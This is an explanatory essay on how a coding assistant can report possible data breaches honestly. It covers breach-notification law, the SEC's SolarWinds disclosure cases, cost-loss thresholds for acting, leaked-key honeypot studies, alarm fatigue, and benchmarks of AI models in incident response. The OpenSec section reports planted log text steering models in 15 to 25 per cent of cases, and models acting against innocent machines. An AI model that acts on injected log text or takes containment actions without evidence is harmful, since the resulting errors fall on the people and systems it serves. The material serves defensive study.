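When NIST issued the previous version of its guidance in 2012, responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues, so responders may find much later that a figure from the first hour was wrong. Nelson and colleagues advise estimating an event's scope early, then reviewing and refining the estimate.

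Early counts are often too low because responders look only where they found the first trace. Nelson and colleagues recommend searching other likely targets too, because a superficial search may make the incident look smaller than it is and let it continue elsewhere. For the shop, that means counting records copied from the database as well as from the bucket.

Counts can also fall. The estimate of 310 customers in case B drops to zero if the address belongs to an employee who was allowed to open the file.

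The assistant should therefore say what each number counts and where it comes from. In case B, the export contains 48,000 customers' records, and this number is unlikely to change because the assistant can count them. The transfer in the logs was large enough to hold about 310 records, and this estimate may go up or down. If the developer hears only the first number, she may tell 48,000 people that a stranger has their data. If she hears only the second, she may assume that the other 47,690 are safe, though nobody can check the 61 days without logs.

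### When a European firm is "aware"

Under the GDPR, a firm must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board considers a firm aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

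The phrase has no percentage attached, so its meaning has to come from examples. In one, a firm detects a possible intrusion into its network and checks whether the intruder has compromised personal data on the system. The firm is aware once it finds that the intruder has done so.

After an alert, the firm may investigate briefly to find out whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB doesn't regard it as aware of one during that time. But the firm can't delay the deadline by leaving the alert unread. It has to start investigating as soon as possible, and if it is slow and a breach is found, the regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

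A firm that loses a USB key may never learn whether a stranger read the data on it, but the EDPB considers the firm aware of a breach as soon as it realises the key is gone. An assistant can likewise report what it has established, even if other questions remain open.

The EDPB then imagines that the key turns up, misfiled, in the firm's own offices. The firm tells the regulator and asks it to amend the report. A firm faces no legal penalty for reporting an incident to a European regulator that turns out not to be a breach. A mistaken letter to 48,000 customers has more serious consequences, and the GDPR sets a higher threshold for notifying them, which is that the breach is likely to pose a high risk to the people concerned.

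A firm can notify the regulator before it has complete information. It can give approximate numbers, say that details are missing and supply them later. An assistant's list of confirmed, suspected and unknown claims helps the firm write this report because it separates what the firm can state now from what it must add later.

In case C, with a full download by an outsider on record, the shop could hardly deny being reasonably certain. Lawyers might disagree about case B. One might say that a 60 to 75 per cent chance that it was a stranger is enough for reasonable certainty, while another might say that the shop has found a possible intrusion and may take an afternoon to trace the address. Either way, the tracing has to start immediately, so the assistant helps most by pointing out that this is the remaining check.

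The developer may also work for an outside agency that runs the shop's systems. The GDPR calls this agency a processor and requires it to tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. The agency doesn't have to assess the risk to customers first, because that is the shop's job. In principle, the EDPB considers the shop aware of the breach once the agency has told it. An agency developer who receives the assistant's message should therefore pass it on, even if she thinks the danger is small.

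### Laws that treat doubt differently

Under the breach rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient data that the privacy rules don't permit is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. To show this, the organisation must consider at least the kind of data, who received it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the risk has been reduced.

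Suppose the bucket in case B belonged to a clinic instead of a shop. The presumption wouldn't settle whether the visitor was a stranger or a nurse working from home. But once the clinic knew the visitor was a stranger, it couldn't avoid notifying patients by saying that nobody could tell how much he had read. The rule sets no numerical threshold for a "low" probability, which is harder to show when logs are missing.

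State laws differ in what they count as a breach. California's law defines it as unauthorised acquisition of data, and a firm must notify residents if it reasonably believes that someone acquired theirs. Florida's law defines it as unauthorised access. New York's covered only acquisition until 2019, when the state added access. If an intruder looked at records on a screen without saving them, that would clearly be a breach under Florida's definition, but a firm in California might argue that the intruder acquired nothing.

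These laws also cover only certain kinds of data, such as social security numbers or bank details together with a name. The shop's names, addresses and order histories might not trigger them, even in case C. An assistant that tells a developer "California requires you to notify" could therefore be giving her wrong advice even if it has described the logs correctly.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What missing logs do |
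|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EDPB reads it | Reasonable certainty that an incident compromised personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Nothing excuses the firm from investigating and reporting what it can establish |
| HIPAA | Access, acquisition, use or disclosure that the privacy rules forbid | They make it harder to rebut the presumption of a breach |
| California | Acquisition of listed kinds of data, or a reasonable belief in it | The firm must judge what it is reasonable to believe |
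| Florida | Access to listed kinds of data, or a reasonable belief in it | The same |

None of these rules requires proof of misuse. In December 2021, the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the French payment company SlimPay €180,000 without such proof. SlimPay had reused customer data in a research project and left it on a server that anyone could reach from the internet between November 2015 and February 2020. The data included the bank details of more than 12 million people.

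The CNIL decided that the lack of evidence of fraud did not affect its finding that SlimPay had failed to secure the data, because the risk of misuse was real whether or not fraud followed. It also decided that the company should have informed the people affected, because there were so many of them and criminals could easily use such data for phishing or identity theft. An assistant that writes "no known misuse, so this isn't a breach" is repeating an argument that a regulator has rejected.

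### The European proposal

The 72-hour deadline may change. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws on 19 November 2025. The Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists a 96-hour deadline and a threshold focused on higher-risk breaches among the amendments.

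The member states' governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps both changes. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a firm would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk to people. The Commission had already proposed the 96 hours, which the law firm describes as new. But the governments want an entry point for reports in each country instead of one for the whole EU, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports.

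None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its position, which was scheduled for 24 November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027. Until the law changes, the limit remains 72 hours, and an assistant that tells a developer she has 96 could cause her to miss the deadline.

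The proposal would raise the level of risk at which a firm must report a breach, but wouldn't change how certain the firm must be that one happened. At present a firm has to report unless a risk is unlikely, so a shop that can't tell whether anyone is at risk should report. Under the proposal it would have to report only if a high risk was likely, so the 61 days of missing logs would make it easier for the shop not to report. An assistant should describe the gap in the logs just as plainly under either rule.

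In June 2026 the EDPB adopted a common form for breach notifications, the *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), with predefined options and guidance for filling them in. It was open for comment until 5 August, after which the Board was to decide when national regulators would start using it. A common form would make it easier for an assistant to collect the right facts, but the firm would still have to decide whether to send it.

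### The dispute over the word "breach"

Lawyers commonly advise firms to write "incident" or "event", and to reserve "breach" for cases where someone has established that the legal definition applies. This is partly for precision. Verizon and the EDPB define "breach" differently, as do California and Florida, so an engineer who writes the word is unlikely to have a particular definition in mind.

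Contracts and insurance policies often require a firm to give notice of a breach within a fixed time, and opponents in a lawsuit can quote the firm's internal messages against it. If an assistant writes "confirmed data breach" on Monday and the firm notifies its regulator on Friday, somebody will ask why it waited. Although the firm can answer that its software had no authority to reach that conclusion, it would prefer to avoid the question.

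The objection to "incident" is that it easily becomes a euphemism. It covers everything from a policy violation to the theft of every record a firm holds, so a firm that has lost its customers' data can use the word for months without lying. People who read that their bank has had an incident may not change their passwords. NCSC New Zealand tells firms not to present attacks as minor glitches, and its model apology says "We have discovered a data breach".

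Avoiding the word "breach" also gives less legal protection than firms may hope. In the EDPB's examples, awareness depends on what the firm has found, whatever the firm calls it. A message that reads "An unknown address downloaded the whole customer file" would start the European notification period at least as surely as "We may have had a breach", because it contains better evidence.

Cases the SEC brought in October 2024 show that careful wording can misrepresent the facts. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software and used it to enter many organisations. Four technology companies found that the hackers probably behind that attack had been in their systems, and the SEC concluded that each had negligently minimised this to investors. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

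- Unisys described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left its systems. It paid $4 million.
- Avaya said that the intruder had accessed a limited number of email messages. It knew that he had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. It paid $1 million.
- Check Point knew of the intrusion but described such attacks and their risks in generic terms. It paid $995,000.
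- Mimecast disclosed its attack but left out what kind of code the intruder had taken and how many encrypted credentials he had accessed. It paid $990,000.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the SEC was judging victims of an attack with hindsight and punishing them for leaving out details that wouldn't have mattered to investors. That objection is reasonable for Mimecast, which did tell the public about the attack, but weaker for Unisys, which described an attack that had already happened as a hypothetical risk.

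A coding assistant writes for developers rather than investors, and a developer deciding which passwords to replace needs the kind of detail that Avaya and Mimecast left out. Avaya's sentence about emails is probably the easiest mistake for an assistant to repeat, because each part of it can be true. An assistant that has found a copied database and a few opened emails has to report both.

None of these cases depended on whether a company had used the word "breach". The lawyers are right that an assistant should avoid the word in a first report, but the assistant has to describe the specific event instead. "An unknown address received all 310 MB of the customer export" is more precise than "breach" and more alarming than "incident", and it is what the log shows. Once the firm or its lawyers have decided that a legal definition of a breach applies, the assistant should use the word too, because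 continuing to say "incident" would obscure that decision.

### Writing for the record

A developer may paste the assistant's message into a ticket, and the ticket may reach a lawyer, an insurer or a regulator. NCSC New Zealand advises firms to write even internal messages as though they could become public. Nelson and colleagues treat the data responders collect as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution, and want firms to preserve its integrity and a record of where it came from.

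An assistant should therefore give the time of each finding and name the log it read. When the evidence changes, it should add a new entry and leave the old one in place, because somebody may later need to show what the shop knew and when. In case B, a second entry might read:

> 16:30. This replaces my 14:10 estimate of a 60 to 75 per cent chance that the address belongs to someone with no right to the data. The address is the home connection of an employee who has permission to use the export, and she confirms that she opened it today. I now have no sign of access by a stranger in the last 30 days. I still don't know whether there was any in the 61 days before that.

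If someone deleted the 14:10 entry to tidy up, the shop would lose its proof that it investigated promptly, and a regulator who learned of the deletion might suspect something worse than a false alarm.

The assistant should leave legal conclusions out of these entries, because it doesn't know where all the customers live, what the shop's contracts require or whether its insurer has a deadline. "You don't need to report this" is as much a legal judgement as "This is a reportable breach", and more dangerous, because nobody is likely to check it. The assistant should still mention the law, since many developers have never heard of the 72-hour deadline. It can say that exposed customer data may carry a reporting deadline, currently 72 hours in Europe from when the firm becomes aware of a breach, and that whoever handles legal matters should see the finding today.

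A developer or her manager may also ask the assistant to soften the record. The assistant can change "breach" to "incident" if the description of the event stays. It should not replace "an unknown address received the full export" with "possible configuration issue", because that is the kind of wording for which Unisys paid $4 million.

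## How likely a breach must be before each action is worth taking

A 22 per cent chance of theft is ample reason to replace a password but far too little to close a shop, so a developer who hears that estimate still has to decide what to do. An assistant should therefore put what it believes and what it recommends in separate sentences, so that she can accept one without the other.

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for getting from a probability to a decision. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. If six villagers leave work for an hour to chase off a wolf, at $10 each, their response costs $60. If they stay at work and the wolf is real, it kills three sheep worth $200 each. Dividing $60 by $600 gives 10 per cent, so the villagers should run whenever they think a wolf is more than 10 per cent likely. In general, an action is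 worth taking when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert. Villagers who follow this rule will often run for nothing. As many as nine alarms in ten could be false, and they would still be no worse off than if they had ignored them all.

### Two actions for the shop

Suppose a thief has been in the bucket. Replacing the database password that was in the open configuration file would cost the online shop 200 euros in work and avert a loss of 40,000 euros. Closing the shop for a day while engineers go through its systems would cost 20,000 euros in lost sales and avert a loss of 25,000 euros. These figures are invented.

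| Action | Cost | Loss averted if there was a theft | Worth taking above | Average loss averted at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the database key | €200 | €40,000 | 0.5% | €8,800 |
| Close the shop for a day | €20,000 | €25,000 | 80% | €5,500 |

In case A, the estimated probability of a breach is 22 per cent after the log search found nothing, so the shop should replace the key and stay open. In case B, the estimate is 60 to 75 per cent, and closing isn't worth it even at 75 per cent. In case C, the theft is confirmed, and closing would leave the shop 5,000 euros better off.

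The loss in the formula includes only what the action can still prevent. Closing the shop today can't undo the copying of an export two months ago. Actions also overlap, so once the shop has secured the bucket and replaced the key, closing for a day might prevent only 10,000 euros of losses. Closing then wouldn't be worth the 20,000 euros it costs, even if the theft were certain.

The rule also shows which checks can wait. Nobody has read the database logs in case A. If they show a stranger using the password, the chance of theft rises well above 80 per cent, so the developer should read them before she decides whether to close, but she can replace the key first. Even if another search with 95 per cent coverage found nothing, the chance would only fall from 22 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, which is still above the 0.5 per cent threshold for replacing the key.

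The assistant usually knows the probability better than the costs. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a warning without a probability makes an unstated assumption about what acting costs the people who hear it. An assistant that writes "close the shop" makes the same kind of assumption. A day's closure on the last Saturday before Christmas might cost 60,000 euros, which the developer knows but the assistant probably doesn't. The assistant can instead tell her that closing makes sense only if the chance of theft is above about 80 per cent, show the two figures behind that threshold, and let her correct them.

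### "Assume compromised"

Advice about leaked keys often includes the phrase "assume compromised", which Claude Code used with McMahon after the LiteLLM attack. The phrase means that the owner should act as if the key was stolen, not that anyone has confirmed the theft. Replacing a key is usually so easy, and a stolen key so harmful, that even a small chance of theft justifies replacing almost any exposed key, and estimating the probability first would waste the owner's time.

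Even specialists can make an exposed key sound like a stolen one. In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak describe planting AWS keys on public websites while working in security at the software company Atlassian. They call all these keys "breached" because anyone could have found them, but report that strangers never tried many of them while they were valid. In the terms used here, all the keys were exposed but only some were misused.

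A developer can make the same slip with worse results. She reads "assume the database key is compromised" and writes "database key compromised" in a ticket. Her manager takes that as a finding and tells customers that an intruder has been in the database. Or she finds no sign of an intruder, decides the assistant was exaggerating, and leaves the old key in place. The assistant can prevent both by giving the reason along with the advice:

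> I recommend replacing the database key today. I have no evidence that anyone has misused it, but replacing it takes so little work that it's worth doing even if the chance of theft is only 1 in 200.

If it later turns out that nobody touched the key, the advice was still right.

### What the calculation leaves out

The shop's own losses are only part of the harm. Suppose warning all 48,000 customers costs the shop 10,000 euros in staff time and lost orders, and saves it 5,000 euros in later complaints if there was a theft. If only the shop's money counts, it should never send the warning. But if the warning would also save each customer an average of 2 euros in fraud after a theft, that adds 96,000 euros to the benefit. The warning is then worth sending if the probability of theft is above about 10 per cent, so at 22 per cent the shop should send it.

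A warning also takes up customers' time. If each of them spends half a euro's worth of time changing passwords and worrying, the cost rises by 24,000 euros and the threshold to about 34 per cent, so the shop should no longer write to them. That reversal depends on the half-euro figure, which is a guess. The formula works well for showing that a cheap fix is clearly worthwhile, but much less well for close questions like this one, which the firm's managers and lawyers have to decide.

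The law may already determine whether a firm must report a breach to a regulator, and the firm can't skip a required report because it costs more than it saves. The GDPR's tests, for example, depend on the risk to the people the records describe, regardless of the firm's costs.

Some actions also destroy evidence. Rebuilding a server, for example, usually wipes its logs. The developer should weigh that loss when deciding whether to act, though it is hard to quantify. Copying the logs first prevents most of the loss and normally takes minutes. If a stranger is using the key right now, the developer should lock them out first and then copy whatever is left.

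### How soon strangers use leaked keys

The 22 per cent figure was calculated from an invented starting probability of 30 per cent. Researchers have tried to measure such probabilities by planting working keys in public places and waiting for somebody to use them. Their results depend heavily on where the keys were planted.

For *Profiling the abuse of exposed secrets in public repositories*, a University of Amsterdam study, Mouw (2020) put AWS keys into public code on four hosting sites. In the main run, ten keys on each site stayed valid for 72 hours. Strangers used all ten on GitHub, one of them in under three minutes, and none on GitLab, Bitbucket or SourceForge.

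In an earlier run, people used only two of ten such keys on GitHub. Mouw had published those in a different format, inside a larger batch of code, and had replaced them after 2 or 24 hours. So even on GitHub, a leaked key isn't certain to be used within a day. In both runs, nobody used the passwords he had planted beside the keys. That is mildly reassuring about the password in the shop's configuration file, although visitors to open buckets may look for different things.

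Bourke and Grzelak found a similar difference between sites. Strangers tried 82 per cent of the keys on a code-hosting site, each about 30 minutes after it was published. On a site for sharing snippets of text, they tried only 9 per cent within the week, after 12 to 48 hours.

The figures for several other places come only from security companies, and they conflict. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by Cybenari in which the fastest use of an exposed key took under a minute on npm, where developers share JavaScript packages, two minutes on the Python Package Index, 47 hours on a web server and 6.9 days on Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software containers. In a test by Clutch Security, described in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers found keys on Docker Hub within minutes and keys on the Python Package Index within several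 hours. The fastest time also describes a single key, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely it is that anybody will use hers.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites, as they stood in September 2025, for exposed keys to 14 services such as AWS, Stripe and OpenAI. They found 1,748 keys that still worked, and these had been public for 12 months on average. The study doesn't show how often thieves used them. If a key still works after a year, nobody has replaced it, but a thief may already have found it.

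### How soon strangers open buckets and databases

The closest match to the shop is a set of decoy AWS storage buckets. Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023), in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, left 112 of them open for six months, each with a fake client list among its files. Somebody listed the files in the first one within 40 minutes. The first download came on day 27, and the average wait for a first download was 78 days. The client list was the most popular file, with 160 downloads from 88 addresses.

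A shop whose bucket was open for 91 days has passed the 78-day average, but that average can only include buckets that somebody downloaded from, so it doesn't mean that most open buckets have a file downloaded by then. The bucket's name also made a large difference, because a visitor has to guess it or find it somewhere. Buckets named after companies such as Tesla and Walmart had visits from 195 addresses each on average. Control buckets with random names that the researchers had told nobody about had visits from about one, and nobody downloaded anything from them.

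In a second experiment, with 120 buckets named after 60 large companies, the researchers added a document containing a login for a server they were monitoring. Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded it, and eight visitors, one of them a security-testing company, tried to log in. The document left out three digits of the password, which may have discouraged some visitors, though three tried all thousand combinations.

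Amazon notified the researchers about only four of the 232 buckets in the two experiments, or about 2 per cent. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that her provider would have warned her.

Frequent scanning of a server is poor evidence of data theft. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated the protocols hospitals use for medical images and records, and concludes that a public server for medical images is likely to be scanned between 4 and 22 times a day. The decoy held no patient files and gave every visitor the same fixed reply, so it could show who connected but not who would have copied anything.

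Open databases seem to be compromised much more often than open buckets. *NoSQL security* (2022) examined databases reachable over the internet and classed 83.3 per cent of the cases involving MongoDB, a popular database program, as already compromised. That figure probably overstates the risk for a typical exposure, because a search like this mostly finds databases that have been neglected for a long time.

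*Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) reprints a ransom note left on a decoy database. The writer claimed to be a Swedish security researcher who had rescued the files from a third party, and wanted 0.1 bitcoin to return them. A note like that confirms that someone got into the database and changed it. Theft is still only suspected, because an intruder can demand a ransom after deleting the data without keeping a copy.

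| Place of exposure | What happened | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Strangers used 10 of 10 keys within 72 hours; 2 of 10 in an earlier run | Mouw |
| GitLab, Bitbucket, SourceForge | Strangers used none of 10 keys on each within 72 hours | Mouw |
| Text-sharing site | Strangers tried 9% of keys within a week | Bourke and Grzelak |
| Package libraries, web servers | Fastest use between under a minute and 47 hours | Security companies only |
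| Bucket with a well-known company's name | First download on day 27 | Izhikevich and colleagues |
| Bucket with a random, unpublished name | No downloads in six months | Izhikevich and colleagues |

None of these studies gives a starting probability for a small online shop. If its bucket has a random name, 5 per cent may be more accurate than 30, while 60 per cent might be reasonable for a bucket named after a famous brand. After the empty search in case A, the chance of theft falls from 5 to about 3 per cent, or from 60 to about 50. The shop should replace the key and stay open in both situations, so the developer can act without first settling on a starting probability.

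She could object that most thieves would never use the key. If only 4 per cent of them did, as in the decoy experiment, and the 40,000 euros were at stake only then, the 22 per cent would fall to about 1 per cent, still twice the threshold. If the name were also random, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent and replacing the key would no longer pay for itself, though a shop that replaced it anyway would waste at most 200 euros.

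### What too many alarms do to people

If the threshold for recommending a new key is a 0.5 per cent chance of theft, an assistant can be right to recommend one 200 times even if only one key was stolen, but the developer will remember the 199 times when there was no theft.

Security analysts face this problem in security operations centres, where they watch a steady stream of automatic alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed.

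The 99 per cent in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate, and it is easy to misread. Most of the alarms he and his colleagues complained about were what the paper calls benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects the pattern it was built to find but the cause is innocent. For example, one customer sells a fold-down side table known as a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to insert it into websites, so every sale set off an alarm. Nobody could switch the alarm off, because a real attack would look the same.

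Analysts also described losing respect for tools that raise alarms without showing why. One said he couldn't confirm whether anything bad had happened without seeing the data behind an alert. Some who work for outside customers admitted that, to be safe, they pass on nearly everything suspicious and leave the customer to sort it out. An assistant that reports every odd log entry would likewise leave the developer to sort them out.

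According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the analysts interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) didn't consider false alarms a significant issue. This may be compatible with results showing that false alarms are a serious problem, because analysts who expect benign triggers and can dismiss them quickly may not count them as false.

Unlike interviews, an experiment can show whether false alarms cause people to ignore later warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and that more false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice,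 though the effect was moderate. Salting imaginary roads is very different from securing a database, but both decisions weigh a small, certain loss against a large, uncertain one.

Roulston and Smith calculated how likely an event should be before a forecaster warns people about it. Their simplest model assumes that the share of people who respond equals the threshold for warning, so if forecasters warn only at 60 per cent or above, 60 per cent of people respond. It also assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When acting costs little relative to the loss, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, however small that ratio is. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather.

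If the assistant followed this literally, it would keep quiet about the shop's key in case A, which would be a mistake. Roulston and Smith assume that people lose patience at a particular rate, but admit that the real rate is poorly understood. They find that raising the threshold saves less than 5 per cent when high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. They suggest giving people the probability, which is better because the forecaster then doesn't need to hold back warnings or inflate them. An assistant can also list an easy fix in its ordinary summary and interrupt the developer only for something that can't wait.

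### Wording or alarm rate

Ignoring an alarm can do great harm. In 2013 attackers put malware into the American retailer Target's network to steal customers' card data. A $1.6 million detection system detected it, and Target's security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to their colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have distrusted the new tool. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from one case whether a better-worded alarm would have led them to act.

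Careful wording can't make alarms useful when nearly all of them are false. Demir and colleagues' scanner flagged about 2 million strings that looked like keys, more than 1,100 for every one that worked. No developer would read that many messages, even if each one gave honest odds. Most of the false matches came from a single loose pattern for GitHub keys, while 85 per cent of the suspected Telegram keys were real. The researchers could remove almost all the false matches by sending each service a harmless request to test whether the key was valid. An assistant with the developer's permission can make the same check before it says anything.

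Cutting false alarms isn't enough either, since people also ignore true ones. Demir and colleagues wrote to the owners of the affected sites, naming the service, the page and the first characters of the exposed key. About half of the keys were gone within two weeks. *Stratosphere* (2023) describes similar warnings to ten organisations with sensitive files in public buckets. Six replied, and five of the buckets stayed public, including one belonging to a company that had said it knew about the problem. These warnings were true and specific, so some owners must have had other reasons for doing nothing. Many of the emails about keys went to general addresses, so perhaps nobody who could fix the problem read them.

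While a coding assistant still reports things it could have checked, its alarm rate probably does more damage than its wording. Once it stops doing that, the wording matters more. The road-salting experiment partly supports this, because false alarms did only moderate harm and people more readily followed warnings that included a probability. An analyst who gets a reason with each alarm can dismiss one about the sale of a side table in seconds and still take the next one seriously.

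## How well AI systems judge signs of a breach and state their certainty

A clearly worded estimate, such as "a 60 to 75 per cent chance that a stranger downloaded the file", will still mislead the developer if the assistant has misread the logs. In 2026 several research groups tested how well AI systems judge signs of an intrusion. Most evidence on whether these systems' stated certainty matches their accuracy comes from fields other than security.

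### Containing the wrong machine

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to simulated incidents of up to 15 steps. In each incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to copy it out. The model reads logs, alerts and emails, and can cut a machine off from the network, block a web domain or reset a user's password. Barnes scored containment by what each model did, not by what it wrote in its report.

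All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but in 45 to 82.5 per cent of the incidents they also acted against at least one innocent target. Only 37.5 to 54.2 per cent of their containment actions came after the model looked up trusted evidence about the target. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, with 40 incidents for each model.

| Model | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Incidents where it acted and got nothing wrong | Actions preceded by trusted evidence |
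|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 7 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 11 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 7 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 39.2% |

Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited until about step 11 before acting and made wrong moves in the fewest incidents. But it made fewer mistakes mostly by acting less. It contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, although all of them had a real attacker. In the incidents where it did act, it acted against an innocent target in 72 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2, which acted at about step 4. Although Sonnet investigated for longer, it looked up trusted evidence about its targets hardly more often than GPT-5.2 did.

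"Calibration" here means restraint. Barnes didn't ask the models how probable anything was, so his results can't show whether their stated certainty was accurate.

The percentages also make the models' behaviour sound worse than it was. An incident counts if the model took even one wrong action, and the models took roughly three wrong actions for every seven right ones. Some of the wrong actions may have been sensible precautions. Resetting an uninvolved employee's password takes minutes and can be worthwhile even when theft is unlikely, but it counts the same as taking a healthy server offline. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. With only 40 incidents per model, a measured rate of 45 per cent could easily reflect a true rate of 30 or 60 per cent.

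Barnes also planted misleading text in the emails and logs, as an attacker might. Crude commands to ignore instructions rarely worked, but when the text fitted the setting, the models acted on details from it in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. An assistant investigating the online shop would face the same risk, because a visitor can write anything in some fields of an access log, such as the browser name.

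### Intrusions that raise no alarm

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested whether models miss signs of a breach. They broke into ten of their own cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each server's disk and the alerts from a security product. Each model had to report what had happened and plan the clean-up. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attack steps were of a kind that sets off alerts. The others left traces that set off no alert, such as an altered settings file.

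The models were good at following alerts. On average they earned 75.4 per cent of the marks for finding malicious programs, files and network addresses, but only 58.8 per cent for finding the mechanisms that would let the attacker keep access after a restart or a clean-up. Few models searched a whole server for such mechanisms, and on two servers nearly every model scored close to zero for this search. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

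On the server that the models handled best, only a few of them fully identified the database copy that the attacker had made and left on the disk. This failure is very close to the shop's problem, because an assistant can identify a break-in correctly and still miss the evidence about the data.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79 per cent for detection and 66 per cent for planning, although it refused to work on one of the ten servers. Newer versions usually beat older ones. Opus 4.5 scored 69.5 per cent for detection, and DeepSeek's score rose from 59.2 to 73.2 per cent between two versions. The leading models in this test and all four in Barnes's test now have successors, so the exact scores are probably out of date. Even the older models found far more than a conventional disk scanner, which scored 2.1 per cent for persistence.

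Some of the weakness comes from poor routine rather than poor understanding. When Wang and colleagues gave the models a written procedure based on the work of human responders, with no answers to the test in it, Opus 4.7's score for finding persistence rose from 68 to 88 per cent. But another model, GLM-5.1, lost 12 points on one server, probably because it stopped looking when it reached the end of the list. A developer who gives an assistant a checklist should therefore tell it to keep looking after the last item.

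Three language models did the grading, including Opus 4.7 itself. No grader noticeably favoured its own family, and a security expert who marked a sample without seeing their scores agreed closely with them. A bigger limitation than possible grader bias is that every model's instructions stated that the server was compromised, while a developer usually needs to find out whether it was. The test included no clean server, so it could not measure how often models raise false alarms.

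### When a search finds nothing

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that includes both attacks and innocent activity. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a security monitoring system and drew 1,247 alerts from it, of which 225 belonged to a staged attack. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had to investigate each alert and then dismiss it or pass it to a human analyst.

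The simplest of the five methods tested had the model run up to three searches and then decide. The other four had it search step by step, take a majority vote over three investigations, criticise its own decision, or write and answer checking questions. The simplest method did best but still dismissed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2 per cent.

Many of these mistakes followed an empty search, which the model treated as showing that nothing had happened. With the step-by-step method, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned something.

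Those empty searches gave almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. In the published counts, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts across the five methods after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4 per cent) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0 per cent of all alerts, so an alert dismissed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Bayes' rule predicts this result when search coverage is close to zero.

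Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate overall. With self-criticism, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. With the checking questions, it corrected 25 and got 132 newly wrong. In most of the reversals after self-criticism, the model had retrieved nothing new, so it was reinterpreting the same evidence. A developer who asks "are you sure?" may likewise get a different answer that is no better. It would be more useful to ask for a search that the assistant hasn't made yet.

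Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses three agents. The first investigates and proposes a decision, the second argues against the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other methods did. It records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence, unless that result supports an innocent explanation. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

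This is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA without investigating anything, though nobody would know in advance which rules to choose. AIDA's designers had also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. It still did well on a second recording with different attacks, where it missed one of 20.

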